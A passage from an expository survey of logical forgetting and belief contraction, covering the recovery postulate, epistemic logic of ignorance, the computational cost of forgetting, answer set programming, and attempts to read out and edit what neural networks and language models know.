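As with simple deletion, the result depends on how the list is written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this sensitivity as an advantage, since two people can hold the same beliefs for different reasons and should then change them differently. The drawback is that if the list contains a and b as the single sentence $a \wedge b$, giving up a also removes b, only because the two were written together.

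### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most debated of the postulates. The Encyclopedia gives an example in its favour, in which someone stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, starts believing it again, and seems to have their original beliefs back. It also gives several counterexamples.

Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, and the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. According to recovery, the reader should believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

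In another example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. New information makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then hear that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so by recovery they must believe again that he is a mass murderer.

The family example has the same problem. Suppose the system gives up c by admitting the world where only a is true, so it still believes a and "b if and only if c". If it later learns that Wyatt is Camila's child after all, it concludes that Camila is married to Xavier. But people have children without marrying, and the new fact isn't about a marriage.

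This happens because contraction by c admits only worlds where c is false, and adding c back excludes exactly those worlds. In terms of sentences, whenever q is in B, "if p, then q" survives contraction by p, because it is true in every world where p is false. The reader of the novel still believes that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son, and this belief later restores the belief that she had a son.

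The argument that the reader should have kept "if p, then q" is that this conditional can never help to derive p. It is automatically true in any world where p is false, so adding it to a set of beliefs rules out no such world. If the enlarged set implies p, the original beliefs must already have implied p on their own. Removing the conditional therefore does nothing towards removing p, and an agent who wants to lose as little as possible has no reason to remove it.

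A defender can add that the counterexamples rely on the reader having believed in the son only because of the novel, which a belief set does not record. This is a fair point, but it is also a reason to doubt that belief sets record enough. If the reader's base lists the son and the daughter as separate entries, giving up "Cleopatra had a child" deletes both, and the later report restores only what it states. In the family example, if the base has shrunk to a and the rule, adding c back does not yield b.

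Whether recovery is desirable also depends on the purpose. For someone who sets a belief aside for the sake of argument, it may be convenient to get everything back, although one of the counterexamples is of this kind. Levi imagines someone who believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, and who asks whether it would have landed heads if tossed. The natural procedure is to remove the belief in the toss and then suppose it again, but recovery brings the heads back too and settles the question in advance. For someone who wants information erased, recovery is plainly a defect, since one reminder of c could restore a marriage that was meant to be gone. (Networks that relearn forgotten facts raise a similar worry.)

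Several logicians have looked for a condition weaker than recovery that still prevents needless losses. Core-retainment allows an agent to drop q only if q contributes to implying p, that is, only if some belief set within B does not contain p but would if q were added. For belief sets, this seemingly milder condition still implies recovery. "If p, then q" never contributes to implying p, so core-retainment forbids dropping it, and adding p back then restores q.

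For belief bases, the corresponding requirement is called relevance. An agent may drop an entry only if some subset of the old list contains the whole new list and does not imply p, but would imply p if the entry were added. Relevance limits losses without implying recovery, because the troublesome conditionals are usually not on the list.

Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied another alternative, severe withdrawal, in 2000. AGM contraction by p leaves out worlds where p is true, even when they are at least as plausible as the worlds it adds. Severe withdrawal adds them too. Suppose the world where Camila is Wyatt's mother but not Xavier's wife is as plausible as the nearest world where c is false. Severe withdrawal by c then adds both worlds, and restoring c leaves it undecided whether Camila is Xavier's wife.

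Severe withdrawal loses more information, sometimes absurdly so. Consider a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. One of these beliefs is false in a world at least as plausible as any world where the other is false. To give up the firmer belief, severe withdrawal has to admit that world as well. So either she cannot stop believing that Shakespeare wrote the play without also giving up her belief about the car, or she cannot give up her belief about the car without also giving up the one about Shakespeare. The Encyclopedia, in its July 2026 revision, still lists finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy recovery as an open problem. Belief bases therefore offer the better definition for erasure, provided that someone can say which beliefs the base contains.

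### How contraction differs from variable forgetting

Eiter and Kern-Isberner compare forgetting with contraction on their wine menu. Forgetting "fish" removed the rule that fish requires white wine. Contraction by "fish" changes nothing, because the menu never entailed that there would be fish, and vacuity requires it to stay as it is in that case.

Depending on what else is in the knowledge base, contracting by a different sentence, "if fish, then white wine", can have the same effect as forgetting "fish". Suppose the knowledge base also contains "if no fish, then white wine". There is then white wine in any case, and the knowledge base is equivalent to one that never mentions fish and contains only "white wine" and "if beef, then red wine". Forgetting "fish" therefore changes nothing of substance. Contraction by "if fish, then white wine" has to remove the belief in white wine, because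 that belief implies the conditional. Eiter and Kern-Isberner conclude that the relationship between the two operations is complicated and needs more study.

Contraction by c and forgetting c give the same result in one important case, when B contains the atomic sentence c and worlds are ranked by the number of atomic sentences on which they differ from the nearest world of B. Since c is true in every world of B, the nearest worlds where c is false differ from a world of B only on c, and these are exactly the twins that variable forgetting adds. In the family example, both operations keep a and b and lose the rule. Forgetting a believed atomic sentence c is therefore a contraction by an agent who would rather give up every connection between c and the rest of the world than any fact that does not mention c. An agent more confident in the family rule than in the record of Camila's marriage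 would choose a different ranking.

Contraction and variable forgetting also differ if the agent believes that c is false. Contraction by c keeps that belief, while variable forgetting removes it. To end up with no belief about whether c is true, an agent using contraction has to contract by whichever of c and "not c" it believes.

### Ignorance and unawareness

The condition that a question is open can itself be a sentence in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. It adds a symbol $\Box$, where $\Box p$ means that the agent knows p. Baral and Zhang, in *Knowledge updates*, work with a system called S5, in which whatever an agent knows is true and the agent always knows what it knows and what it does not. They treat forgetting p as an update with the effect

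$$\neg \Box p \wedge \neg \Box \neg p,$$

so that the agent knows neither p nor its negation. An update should change both the actual world and the agent's knowledge as little as possible.

This condition is stronger than success, which concerns only p. An agent who knew c satisfies it by starting to treat at least one world where c is false as possible. The family example has the same four candidates as before, and the condition does not determine which one results. It also describes only the later state, so someone who has never heard of Camila satisfies it too.

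Hans van Ditmarsch and colleagues built a logic in which forgetting is an event, with the same condition holding afterwards. They distinguish several things that can happen to an agent who forgets. Henry, whose car keys are in the refrigerator, could wake from the nap in any of three states:

- Henry wonders whether the keys are in the refrigerator and does not know. This is ignorance.
- The question does not occur to Henry at all. This is unawareness.
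- Henry realizes that he no longer knows where the keys are. This is introspective forgetting.

Contraction produces ignorance, because the agent stops believing the sentence but keeps it in its language. Unawareness is closer to removing a symbol from the signature. An agent without a word for c cannot believe that it does not know c, because that belief also mentions c. In S5, however, an agent that does not know c knows that it does not know c, so S5 with a single fixed language cannot represent unawareness.

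For the same reason, S5 automatically makes an agent aware of its own ignorance. Realizing that one has *forgotten* takes more, since Henry also has to know that he once knew, so the logic needs a way to refer to the past. An agent that realizes this also keeps some information. If a system knows it has forgotten whether Wyatt is Camila's child, it still knows that there was an answer and that somebody once supplied it. Kant's note about forgetting Lampe preserved knowledge of this kind. For erasure, unawareness would be safer than introspective forgetting, although neither affects what the system can work out from other facts once someone asks the question again.

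Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, examine how an agent becomes ignorant. Alice believes that her office door is closed. Bob tells her that it might be open, and she suspends judgement. Dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what agents believe, normally represents an announcement by eliminating possible worlds, which cannot restore a possibility that the agent has ruled out. The usual repair ranks both worlds and events by plausibility and lets events change the ranking of worlds. The ranking of events takes precedence, and the old ranking of worlds breaks ties. Two worlds that start out unequal can therefore swap places but never become equally plausible. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no event in such a system can take Alice from believing that the door is closed to having no opinion.

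Their own operation works directly on the worlds an agent considers possible. If Alice believes p, the announcement that p might be false adds every available world where p is false. If she does not believe p, it changes nothing. In AGM terms, this resembles selecting all the remainders, so how much Alice loses depends on which worlds are initially available. If all eight worlds are available, applying the operation to c in the family removes a, b and the rule. If only the seven worlds that obey the rule are available, the operation still removes both a and b but keeps the rule.

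Several AGM postulates fail once beliefs can be about beliefs. After Bob's remark, Alice believes that she does not believe the door is closed. She did not believe this before, so contraction has added a belief, which violates the inclusion postulate. An introspective agent that loses a belief also learns that the belief is gone. Inclusion still holds for sentences about the world, such as those about doors and marriages.

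Success can fail too. Suppose Bob says instead that Alice might have a false belief that the door is closed. She stops believing that it is closed, so she becomes certain that she has no false belief about it, which is what Bob asked her to doubt. For sentences that are not about beliefs, success always holds as long as some available world makes the sentence false. Recovery also fails in general, because adding the sentence back may not restore the original arrangement of worlds.

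Belardinelli and Zhang also drop the assumption that agents are right about their own beliefs. They describe an employer who professes a belief in gender equality but consistently favours one gender when hiring. On one reading, the employer believes that candidates of that gender are better qualified, but falsely believes that he or she does not believe this. In a logic that allows this, an agent can sincerely report having forgotten c while still believing it.

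## When logical forgetting is impossible or too costly

Boole's substitution forgets an atomic sentence c by replacing the knowledge base with two copies, one with c true and one with c false, so its length at most doubles. Each further sentence forgotten can double it again, and forgetting twenty can produce about a million copies. Many of these are redundant and can be simplified at each step, but simplification has limits. In some logics, forgetting has no result that can be written down.

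### Forgetting many sentences at once

*Propositional Independence* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis 2011, first published in 2003) gives a short argument that forgetting is slow in general. If someone forgets every atomic sentence in a formula, the result has no vocabulary left, so it is equivalent to $\top$ or to $\bot$. It is equivalent to $\top$ exactly when the original formula was true in at least one world. A quick general method of forgetting would therefore give a quick way to decide whether a formula is true in at least one world, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. That decision is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and a quick method for any NP-complete problem would prove that P, the class of problems that are quick to solve, equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Few experts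 believe that the two classes are equal.

This argument concerns time rather than length, since the final result is a single symbol. For length, Lang and colleagues use a different assumption to prove that the shortest formula for the result can grow faster than any fixed power of the original length. They assume that NP ∩ coNP is not contained in P/poly. If it were, then roughly speaking, small circuits could settle every question whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs, and complexity theorists consider this unlikely. The limit on length holds however long one searches for a short formula.

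*The ghosts of forgotten things* (Liberatore, 2020) shows that a formula can grow when the forgotten term served as an abbreviation for its causes, which then have to appear in full every time. Suppose a low battery, a faulty backup power supply and a blackout together stop a laptop from starting, and this leaves a report unfinished, a film unwatched and a game unplayed. Four rules can state this, with ten occurrences of atomic sentences in total. Forgetting the laptop leaves three rules, each of which repeats all three causes, for a total of twelve occurrences. With ten causes and ten effects, the total would rise from 31 to 110.

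Liberatore treats such growth as a sign that the forgotten sentence was closely tied to the rest. Growth has to be measured between the shortest equivalent versions before and after forgetting. If a formula of length 100 has an equivalent of length 5, and the shortest result of forgetting has length 10, the formula has grown. Deciding whether the result fits within a given length is very hard. For arbitrary clauses, the problem lies between the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts at NP and adds one alternation between "for every" and "there is" at each step.

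### Forms that make it easy

How hard it is to forget a fact depends heavily on how the knowledge base is written. Wang (2015), in *On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments*, and Lang and colleagues together cover the main cases. A Horn clause, such as the family rule $a \wedge b \rightarrow c$, has at most one unnegated atomic sentence.

| Form of the knowledge base | How to forget c | Cost of forgetting many sentences |
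| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent cases joined by "or" | Delete c and $\neg c$ from every case | Linear time |
| The full list of prime implicates | Delete every clause that mentions c | Polynomial time |
| Clauses with at most two members | Resolve on c, then delete the clauses with c | About $kn^2$ steps for k sentences and n clauses |
| Horn clauses | The same | Can be exponential |
| Arbitrary clauses | The same | Can be exponential |

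Forgetting is easy with two-member clauses because resolving two of them gives another clause with at most two members, and a given vocabulary allows only a limited number of those. Resolving Horn clauses also gives only Horn clauses, but these can get longer and more numerous. In Wang's example, a grant requires ten certificates, and approval from either of two offices is enough for each certificate. That takes 21 rules. Forgetting the certificates leaves one rule for every way of picking an office for each of them, which makes 1,024 rules, and Wang shows that no set of Horn clauses of polynomial length is equivalent. The growth comes from requiring Horn clauses, since a single sentence outside the Horn form can say that anyone with at least one of the two approvals for every certificate gets the grant. The limit that Lang and colleagues prove is more serious because it holds even when any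 formula is allowed.

Rewriting an arbitrary knowledge base in a form that makes forgetting easy, as a list of cases or of prime implicates, can take exponential space. The rewriting then only moves the work to an earlier stage, though this may still be worthwhile if people will query the result many times.

Memory can run out before time does. Liberatore (2022), in *Four algorithms for propositional forgetting*, points out that substitution, prime implicates and resolution can all fill an exponential amount of memory even when the result is tiny. A program could avoid this by going through the truth assignments to the remaining sentences one at a time and outputting a clause to exclude each assignment that conflicts with the knowledge base. This needs very little working memory but always takes exponential time. Liberatore's best algorithm improves on it by backtracking. It assigns values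 to the remaining sentences before the forgotten ones, abandons a branch when it reaches a contradiction, and builds a clause from the point where that happened. In Liberatore's experiments it was the fastest of the four and used about as much memory as the best of the others, or less. But it builds its output from scratch, so an owner who had written a readable knowledge base may not recognize the result.

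### Checking someone else's work

Suppose an engineer presents K′ as the result of forgetting certain atomic sentences from K. It is easy to check whether those sentences still occur in K′. K′ contains nothing new if it follows from K, and checking this is coNP-complete. (In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, in this case a world where K is true and K′ is false.) Checking that K′ has kept everything it should is harder. For arbitrary clauses, Wang proves that this is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because for every world of K′ one has to find values of the forgotten sentences that make K true. With Horn clauses, both checks become one level easier, so the check for new content is quick and the check for losses is coNP-complete.

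An auditor who cares only about erasure can skip the hardest of the three checks, but anyone who has to keep using the knowledge base needs it, because an empty K′ would pass the other two.

Even finding out whether K depends on c can be hard. K may mention c without depending on it, as "c or not c" does. Lang and colleagues show that K is independent of c exactly when $K[c/\top]$ and $K[c/\bot]$ are equivalent, and that deciding whether a formula is independent of given atomic sentences is coNP-complete.

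### Results that no sentence can express

In propositional logic the result of forgetting may be enormous, but it always exists. Predicate logic doesn't guarantee this for whole relations. Take a knowledge base with two sentences:

- Every human is an animal.
- Every animal has a parent that is an animal.

Forgetting "animal" should keep whatever these sentences imply about humans and parents, namely that every human has a parent, that parent has a parent, and so on without end. Jung and colleagues discuss a knowledge base of this form and note that no single first-order sentence expresses what remains.

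Lin and Reiter's definition does give a result, but only by adding "there is some relation such that" to the language. In this example, the result means that an infinite line of ancestors starts from every human. Yan Zhang and Yi Zhou responded in *Forgetting Revisited* (2010) by calling this operation strong forgetting and distinguishing it from weak forgetting. Weak forgetting, like Delgrande's definition, keeps all the first-order consequences that do not mention the relation, so it always has a result. In this example, the result is one sentence for each number n, stating that every human has a line of n ancestors.

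Weak and strong forgetting can give different results. Suppose a human has infinitely many parents, which the knowledge base allows. The line of ancestors through the first parent ends after one person, the line through the second after two, the line through the third after three, and so on. Every sentence that weak forgetting keeps is true of this human, but strong forgetting requires an infinite line of ancestors, and there is none. When a first-order sentence does express the result of strong forgetting, the two agree, because that sentence is itself a consequence of the knowledge base that doesn't mention the forgotten relation, so weak forgetting keeps it. I think weak forgetting is the better choice for most purposes, since it gives up only what first-order sentences could not have expressed anyway.

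An infinite set is still awkward to store. This problem matters in description logics, most of which are restricted versions of predicate logic in which a computer can always decide whether a statement follows from others. People use them to write ontologies, the large formal vocabularies of fields such as medicine. Jung and colleagues report results for two description logics, EL and ALC. EL has little more than "and" and "has some", which is enough to express the two sentences about animals. ALC adds "or", "not" and "has only".

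| | EL | ALC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether a finite result exists | Complete for exponential time | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| Length of the result, if there is one | At most triply exponential | At most triply exponential |

The bound on length is tight in both logics. For EL, the proof uses a knowledge base with an n-digit binary counter that measures the height of a tree whose branches all split in two. If everything at the bottom of a full tree about $2^n$ levels high belongs to one of two kinds, then whatever is at the top has a certain property. A few rules can express this with the counter, but without it every possible tree needs its own rule, and the number of trees squares with each level, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

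In practice, existing programs can forget symbols from fairly large, realistic ontologies. When no finite result exists, they can keep only consequences up to a fixed depth, such as ten generations of ancestors, add an operator for endless repetition to the language, or introduce an auxiliary symbol. In the example, introducing the symbol D produces "every human is a D" and "every D has a parent that is a D", which is the original knowledge base with "animal" renamed. This result may suit someone who wants to simplify an ontology, but it would hardly satisfy someone who wants the concept of an animal removed.

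### Programs that reason from absence

So far, adding a sentence has never taken a consequence away. Answer set programming, a method of solving problems with logical rules, drops this assumption. Its rules can contain "not", which here means that there is no way to derive something. Consider a program about a journey:

$$t \leftarrow p \qquad\quad h \leftarrow \text{not } p \qquad\quad p \leftarrow \text{not not } p$$

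If the trains ran (p), someone bought a ticket (t). If there is no reason to think the trains ran, someone hired a car (h). The third rule allows a solution to include p or leave it out.

Such a solution is called an answer set. To test a set Y of atomic sentences, one deletes every rule with a "not" condition that is false in Y, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. Y is an answer set if it satisfies the resulting rules and no smaller subset of Y does. The journey program has two answer sets, {p, t} and {h}. Forgetting p should leave {t} and {h}.

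This is not enough if someone later adds rules. The demand for strong persistence is that the two programs also agree after any such addition. Let P be the program, V the set of forgotten atoms and $f(P, V)$ the program after forgetting. Then

$$AS(f(P,V) \cup R) = \{\,Y \setminus V : Y \in AS(P \cup R)\,\}$$

for every set of rules R that does not mention V, where AS stands for the answer sets of a program. Gonçalves, Knorr and colleagues (2017), in *When You Must Forget*, argue that this property best captures forgetting in answer set programming. They also give the journey program, with other letters, as one from which nobody can forget p in this way. Four choices of R are enough to see why.

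| Rules added to the program | Answer sets, leaving out p |
| --- | --- |
| none | {t} and {h} |
| t | {t} and {t, h} |
| h | {h} and {t, h} |
| $t \leftarrow h$ and $h \leftarrow t$ | {t, h} |

Suppose some program F without p had the same answer sets in all four rows. Since {t, h} is an answer set once t is added, it must satisfy F. It is not an answer set when nothing is added, so some smaller set must satisfy the rules that remain after the conditions of F are evaluated against {t, h}. That smaller set can't be {t}, because {t} would still satisfy those rules after t is added, and {t, h} would then not be an answer set in the second row. The third row rules out {h} for the same reason, which leaves the empty set. But the empty set also satisfies the two rules in the last row, so {t, h} would not be an answer set there. This contradicts the table, so no such F exists.

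Gonçalves and colleagues build on an exact criterion for when forgetting with strong persistence is possible. For a candidate answer set Y without the forgotten atoms, each relevant way of putting those atoms back gives a collection of obstacles, which are smaller sets that can prevent Y from being an answer set. The original program plus R has Y as an answer set when R removes every obstacle in at least one of these collections. A program without the forgotten atoms has only one collection for Y. It can therefore match the original if one of the original's collections is contained in all the others, because removing any of the others then removes that one too. Forgetting with strong persistence is possible exactly when such a least collection exists for every candidate that has any collections. For {t, h}, the only obstacle is {h} if p is false and {t} if p is true, so neither collection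 contains the other and p cannot be forgotten with strong persistence.

A court may order the removal of p regardless, and Gonçalves and colleagues have this kind of case in mind. They show that strong persistence amounts to three properties: forgetting adds no answer sets, it loses none, and unrelated rules can be added before or after forgetting with the same result. They describe three kinds of operation, each of which gives up one of these properties.

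- Keeping only the obstacles that all the collections share never loses an answer set but may add some. In the journey program there are no shared obstacles, so {t, h} becomes an answer set, and the program now allows both a ticket and a car.
- Keeping every obstacle from every collection never adds an answer set but may lose some. If the program had no rule about hiring a car, this method would lose {t}, although perfect forgetting is possible in that case.
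- Using the least collection where there is one, and all the obstacles otherwise, preserves the answer sets exactly. But the order now matters, and the operation may change rules that never mentioned p.

All three methods remove p and differ only in how they damage the rest of the program. Computational complexity doesn't help in choosing between them, because checking that a program is a correct result of forgetting is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy in each case. The right choice depends on what the program will be used for. A new answer set is a possibility that the original program excluded, which seems worse in a safety check than in a travel planner.

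Strong persistence is easier to satisfy when future additions are limited. Jung and colleagues report that forgetting is always possible when R may contain only facts, which is consistent with the last row of the table, where rules are needed. Forgetting is also always possible for Horn programs, which do not use "not".

Producing a readable result is a separate difficulty. General methods compute which sets the new program should accept, then build rules to match. Berthold, Gonçalves and colleagues (2019) report in *A Syntactic Operator for Forgetting that Satisfies Strong Persistence* that, for one three-rule program, this yields 20 rules where two would do. Their operation edits the rules that mention the forgotten atom and leaves the others largely as they were. If t follows from q, and q follows from either s or w, forgetting q replaces the rules about q with "t if s" and "t if w". The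 operation achieves strong persistence whenever that is possible and still gives a usable program when it isn't. They also identify a class of programs, recognizable in linear time, from which one can always forget a given atom.

### Contractions that no program computes

Dominik Klumpp and Jandson Ribeiro proved in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* that in every logic with infinitely many sentences that are not equivalent to one another, infinitely many AGM contractions are uncomputable, meaning that no program could carry them out. The usual remedy of restricting the belief sets an agent may hold does not remove the problem.

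A counting argument shows why some contractions cannot be computed. Suppose an agent has infinitely many beliefs, no two of them equivalent, and at least two acceptable ways of giving up each one. The six basic postulates allow the choice for each belief to be made independently, so every infinite series of choices defines a different contraction. There are as many such series as real numbers, but only as many programs as whole numbers, so most of these contractions have no program that computes them.

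Some contractions are still computable. Klumpp and Ribeiro construct an infinite class of them for linear temporal logic, which describes endless sequences of moments with words such as "always" and "eventually". They represent beliefs with Büchi automata, finite machines that accept or reject infinite sequences. Each sequence serves as a world. To give up a belief, the agent has to allow some sequences where the belief is false. If a program can supply an automaton for those sequences, a standard construction merges it with the automaton for the old beliefs. The resulting contractions satisfy both the basic and supplementary postulates.

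### The price of one fact

Someone who wants to forget c alone avoids most of this. Clauses that do not mention c stay exactly as they are. If a knowledge base has a million clauses, of which ten contain c and ten contain $\neg c$, resolution replaces those twenty with at most a hundred. Checking for losses is easier too, because the auditor can compute the correct result and then only has to ask whether it follows from K′. Wang shows that forgetting takes polynomial time for any fixed number of atomic sentences, so adding a synonym or a premise or two to the list is usually affordable. (The guarantee weakens quickly, since the bound for k sentences and n clauses is $n^{2^k}$.)

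In predicate logic, Lin and Reiter's fact forgetting works by substitution, so its result is always a first-order sentence, even where forgetting the whole relation has no such result. Contraction by c takes equally little computation when it coincides with variable forgetting. In other cases, someone has to supply a ranking of worlds or beliefs, which can take more effort than the computation.

In answer set programming, forgetting a single atom can be impossible even in a small program, such as the three-rule journey program. In classical logic, by contrast, forgetting one fact takes little computation once the formula is available. But a trained network does not come with a formula, and extracting one is the computationally demanding step.

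## Stating what a network knows as a set of sentences

For some small networks, the network's behaviour determines the formula that states what it knows, up to logical equivalence. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) studies one such kind, binary networks. A binary network takes only 0s and 1s as inputs, and its output counts as 1 if it reaches a threshold and as 0 otherwise. The weights can be any numbers. If each input is an atomic sentence, then a list of input values such as 0, 1, 1 is a world. The network's knowledge is the formula that is true in exactly the worlds where the output is 1.

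A readout is a fixed procedure R that assigns a set of sentences R(N) to a network N. Given a readout, the logical definitions apply to networks. An update that turns N into N′ meets contraction's success postulate for a sentence c if c follows from R(N) but not from R(N′). It counts as variable forgetting if R(N′) is equivalent to forget(R(N), c). Both conditions depend on R, so a different readout can give a different result for the same two networks.

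### A network that counts to two

One of Aravanis's networks has three inputs and 100 hidden units, and it learned to output 1 when at least two inputs are 1. With $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the inputs, its formula is

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3).$$

The equivalent formula $(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (x_1 \vee x_3) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$ is easier to use here. In this readout, the network knows "$x_1$ or $x_2$" because that sentence is true of every input for which the output is 1.

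Forgetting $x_1$ means joining two versions of the formula with "or". The formula becomes $x_2 \vee x_3$ when $x_1$ is true and $x_2 \wedge x_3$ when $x_1$ is false, so the result is $x_2 \vee x_3$. Contraction by "$x_1$ or $x_2$" has to add a world where both are false, either 0, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1. If plausibility depends on Hamming distance, the number of inputs on which two worlds differ, then 0, 0, 1 is more plausible, because it differs from the accepted world 0, 1, 1 in one place, while 0, 0, 0 differs from every accepted world in at least two. The result is $x_3 \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2)$. Both operations keep the output at 1 wherever it was already 1, so the table lists only the four inputs for which the trained network outputs 0.

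| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Trained network | After forgetting $x_1$ | After contraction by $x_1 \vee x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the inputs are three smoke sensors and the output is an alarm. After forgetting, sensor 1 has no effect on the alarm, which sounds whenever sensor 2 or sensor 3 detects smoke. After contraction, all three sensors still matter. The only change is that sensor 3 can now set off the alarm alone, so an alarm no longer guarantees that sensor 1 or 2 detected smoke.

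Disconnecting sensor 1 differs from forgetting it. A single unit can compute "at least two" by checking whether $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$. Without the connection from $x_1$, the condition becomes $x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$, so the alarm needs both remaining sensors. An alarm then implies that sensor 2 detected smoke, which it did not imply before. Disconnecting the sensor has added an implication, which variable forgetting never does. To forget $x_1$, an engineer would also have to lower the threshold to 1.

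In this readout, a network that knows more outputs 1 for fewer inputs. Aravanis's network output 1 for every input at the start of training, so it knew only tautologies. It then passed through "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "$x_1$ or $x_2$" before reaching the final formula. Forgetting $x_3$ from the final formula gives "$x_1$ or $x_2$" again, so in this run variable forgetting undoes the last stage of learning.

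Aravanis also shows that every training step amounts to a revision followed by a contraction. A revision adds a sentence and gives up whatever conflicts with it. The result is limited because it uses a crude kind of belief change that treats all worlds outside the current beliefs as equally plausible, which guarantees that suitable sentences exist for any change from one consistent formula to another. A second theorem uses better-behaved operations, but it covers only training runs in which each stage corrects some disagreements with every later stage and introduces no new ones.

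### The cost of writing the formula down

Aravanis trained another network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in 10-by-10 images made of black and white pixels. Its truth table has $2^{100}$ rows, or about $10^{30}$, and Aravanis followed the network's training on just 30 images. Analyzing a larger network requires a method that doesn't list the rows.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles networks into logical circuits. It requires every unit, including the hidden ones, to output 0 or 1, so that each unit can be written as a logical formula. For example, one unit outputs 1 when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \geq 0.52$. If C is false, this holds when at least one of A and B is true, and if C is true, it holds only when both are. The compiler translates each unit, connects the results as the units are connected in the network, and rewrites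 the whole as a circuit that makes questions about the network easy to answer.

Compiling even a single unit into a diagram is NP-hard. The general bound on the diagram's size grows as $2^{n/2}$ for n inputs, which is about $10^{38}$ for 256 inputs. If the weights are whole numbers, the bound falls to n times the sum of their absolute values, so rounding the weights makes compilation much easier. Shi and colleagues trained single units to tell 0s from 1s in images of 256 pixels. With two digits of precision, the units were still 98.6% accurate, but with five digits the compiler ran out of memory in all ten cases. The resulting formula is exact only for the rounded unit, so an auditor who uses it examines a slightly different network from the one in use.

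A whole network for the same task, with 98.74% accuracy, was compiled without rounding into a circuit of 5,900 nodes. The circuit made it possible to find three pixels in one image of a 0 such that, whenever those three are white, the network outputs "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are, even if they form a clear 1. Ordinary test images would have been unlikely to reveal this. Once the circuit exists, forgetting one pixel also takes little compute, because joining two such circuits with "or" takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

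A larger network may still fail to compile. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that the worst-case size of such circuits still grows exponentially with the size of the formula. A better compiler cannot avoid this difficulty in general. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) gives a fast way to turn any set of clauses into a network, so a fast way to answer logical questions about all networks would also answer them about all sets of clauses.

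Exact translations also exist for networks that are not binary. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) translates networks, up to a rescaling of the numbers, into a logic where sentences can be true to a degree. But the atomic sentences in such translations describe the network's inputs. For a network that generates text, the formula would describe which strings make "Wyatt" a likely next word, but it would contain no symbol for the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt.

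### Asking questions instead

Researchers ask the network questions to get sentences about Camila rather than about strings. The readout consists of the questions and a rule for turning the answers into sentences.

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) writes out a network's knowledge as statements on a very large scale. A program asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush in the form of subject, relation and object. It then asked about every new name in the answers, and so on. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) report in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* that the program produced 101 million statements in 27 hours, at a cost of $3,500, before stopping at a preset depth.

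The result looks like a knowledge base, but it has no fixed signature. Its statements use 567,000 different relations. A later version, built from GPT-4.1, merges relations and classes with similar names, but *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) still reports "person" and "human" as separate classes.

The vocabulary also changes from run to run. Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-4.1-mini about ancient Babylon ten times with identical settings. The runs produced similar numbers of names, about 1,670 on average, but only a third of the names found in either of two runs appeared in both. Many of the others had a close match with different wording. Well-known names were more stable than obscure ones, which is a problem for erasure because most people who request it are obscure. In Italian, German and French, some runs had not ended after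 96 hours, mainly because the network kept producing new variants of old names, such as "Elam's government" and "Elam's government during the Babylonian period".

Variable forgetting requires a list of symbols, and because synonyms are endless, an auditor has to choose which symbols to include. Any claim that the network has forgotten the relation "child" holds only for the names and relations on that list.

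### What follows from the answers

In logic, a belief set contains all its consequences, but a network's answers may not contain all of theirs. Hector Levesque's 1984 distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs fits this case. Explicit beliefs are the ones an agent actually holds, and implicit beliefs are everything that must be true if the explicit ones are. Explicit beliefs obey first-degree entailment, the weak logic in Delgrande's example, so an agent can explicitly believe a, b and the family rule without explicitly believing c. If a network answered correctly about Xavier's son and Xavier's wife but not about Camila's child, c would be only an implicit belief.

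In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) provide the best-controlled evidence on how far networks draw such consequences. They trained a small network from scratch on sentences about an invented world, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. In this world, a person's education makes some occupations more likely than others. The sentences also included "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". The network memorized more than 90% of 100,000 facts. They then changed single facts through brief further training and compared the results with the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign.

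The edited facts changed as intended. But where a new education should have changed the most likely occupation, the network gave the right occupation in only 1% of cases. After an edit that sent Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, the network completed the plain sentence correctly but did not accept the statement that this sentence "is true". It had learned sentences with "and" and "not", but its outputs did not follow the meanings of these words. The network was tiny, with 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues expect that a larger one might do better. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can change an explicit belief without changing its consequences.

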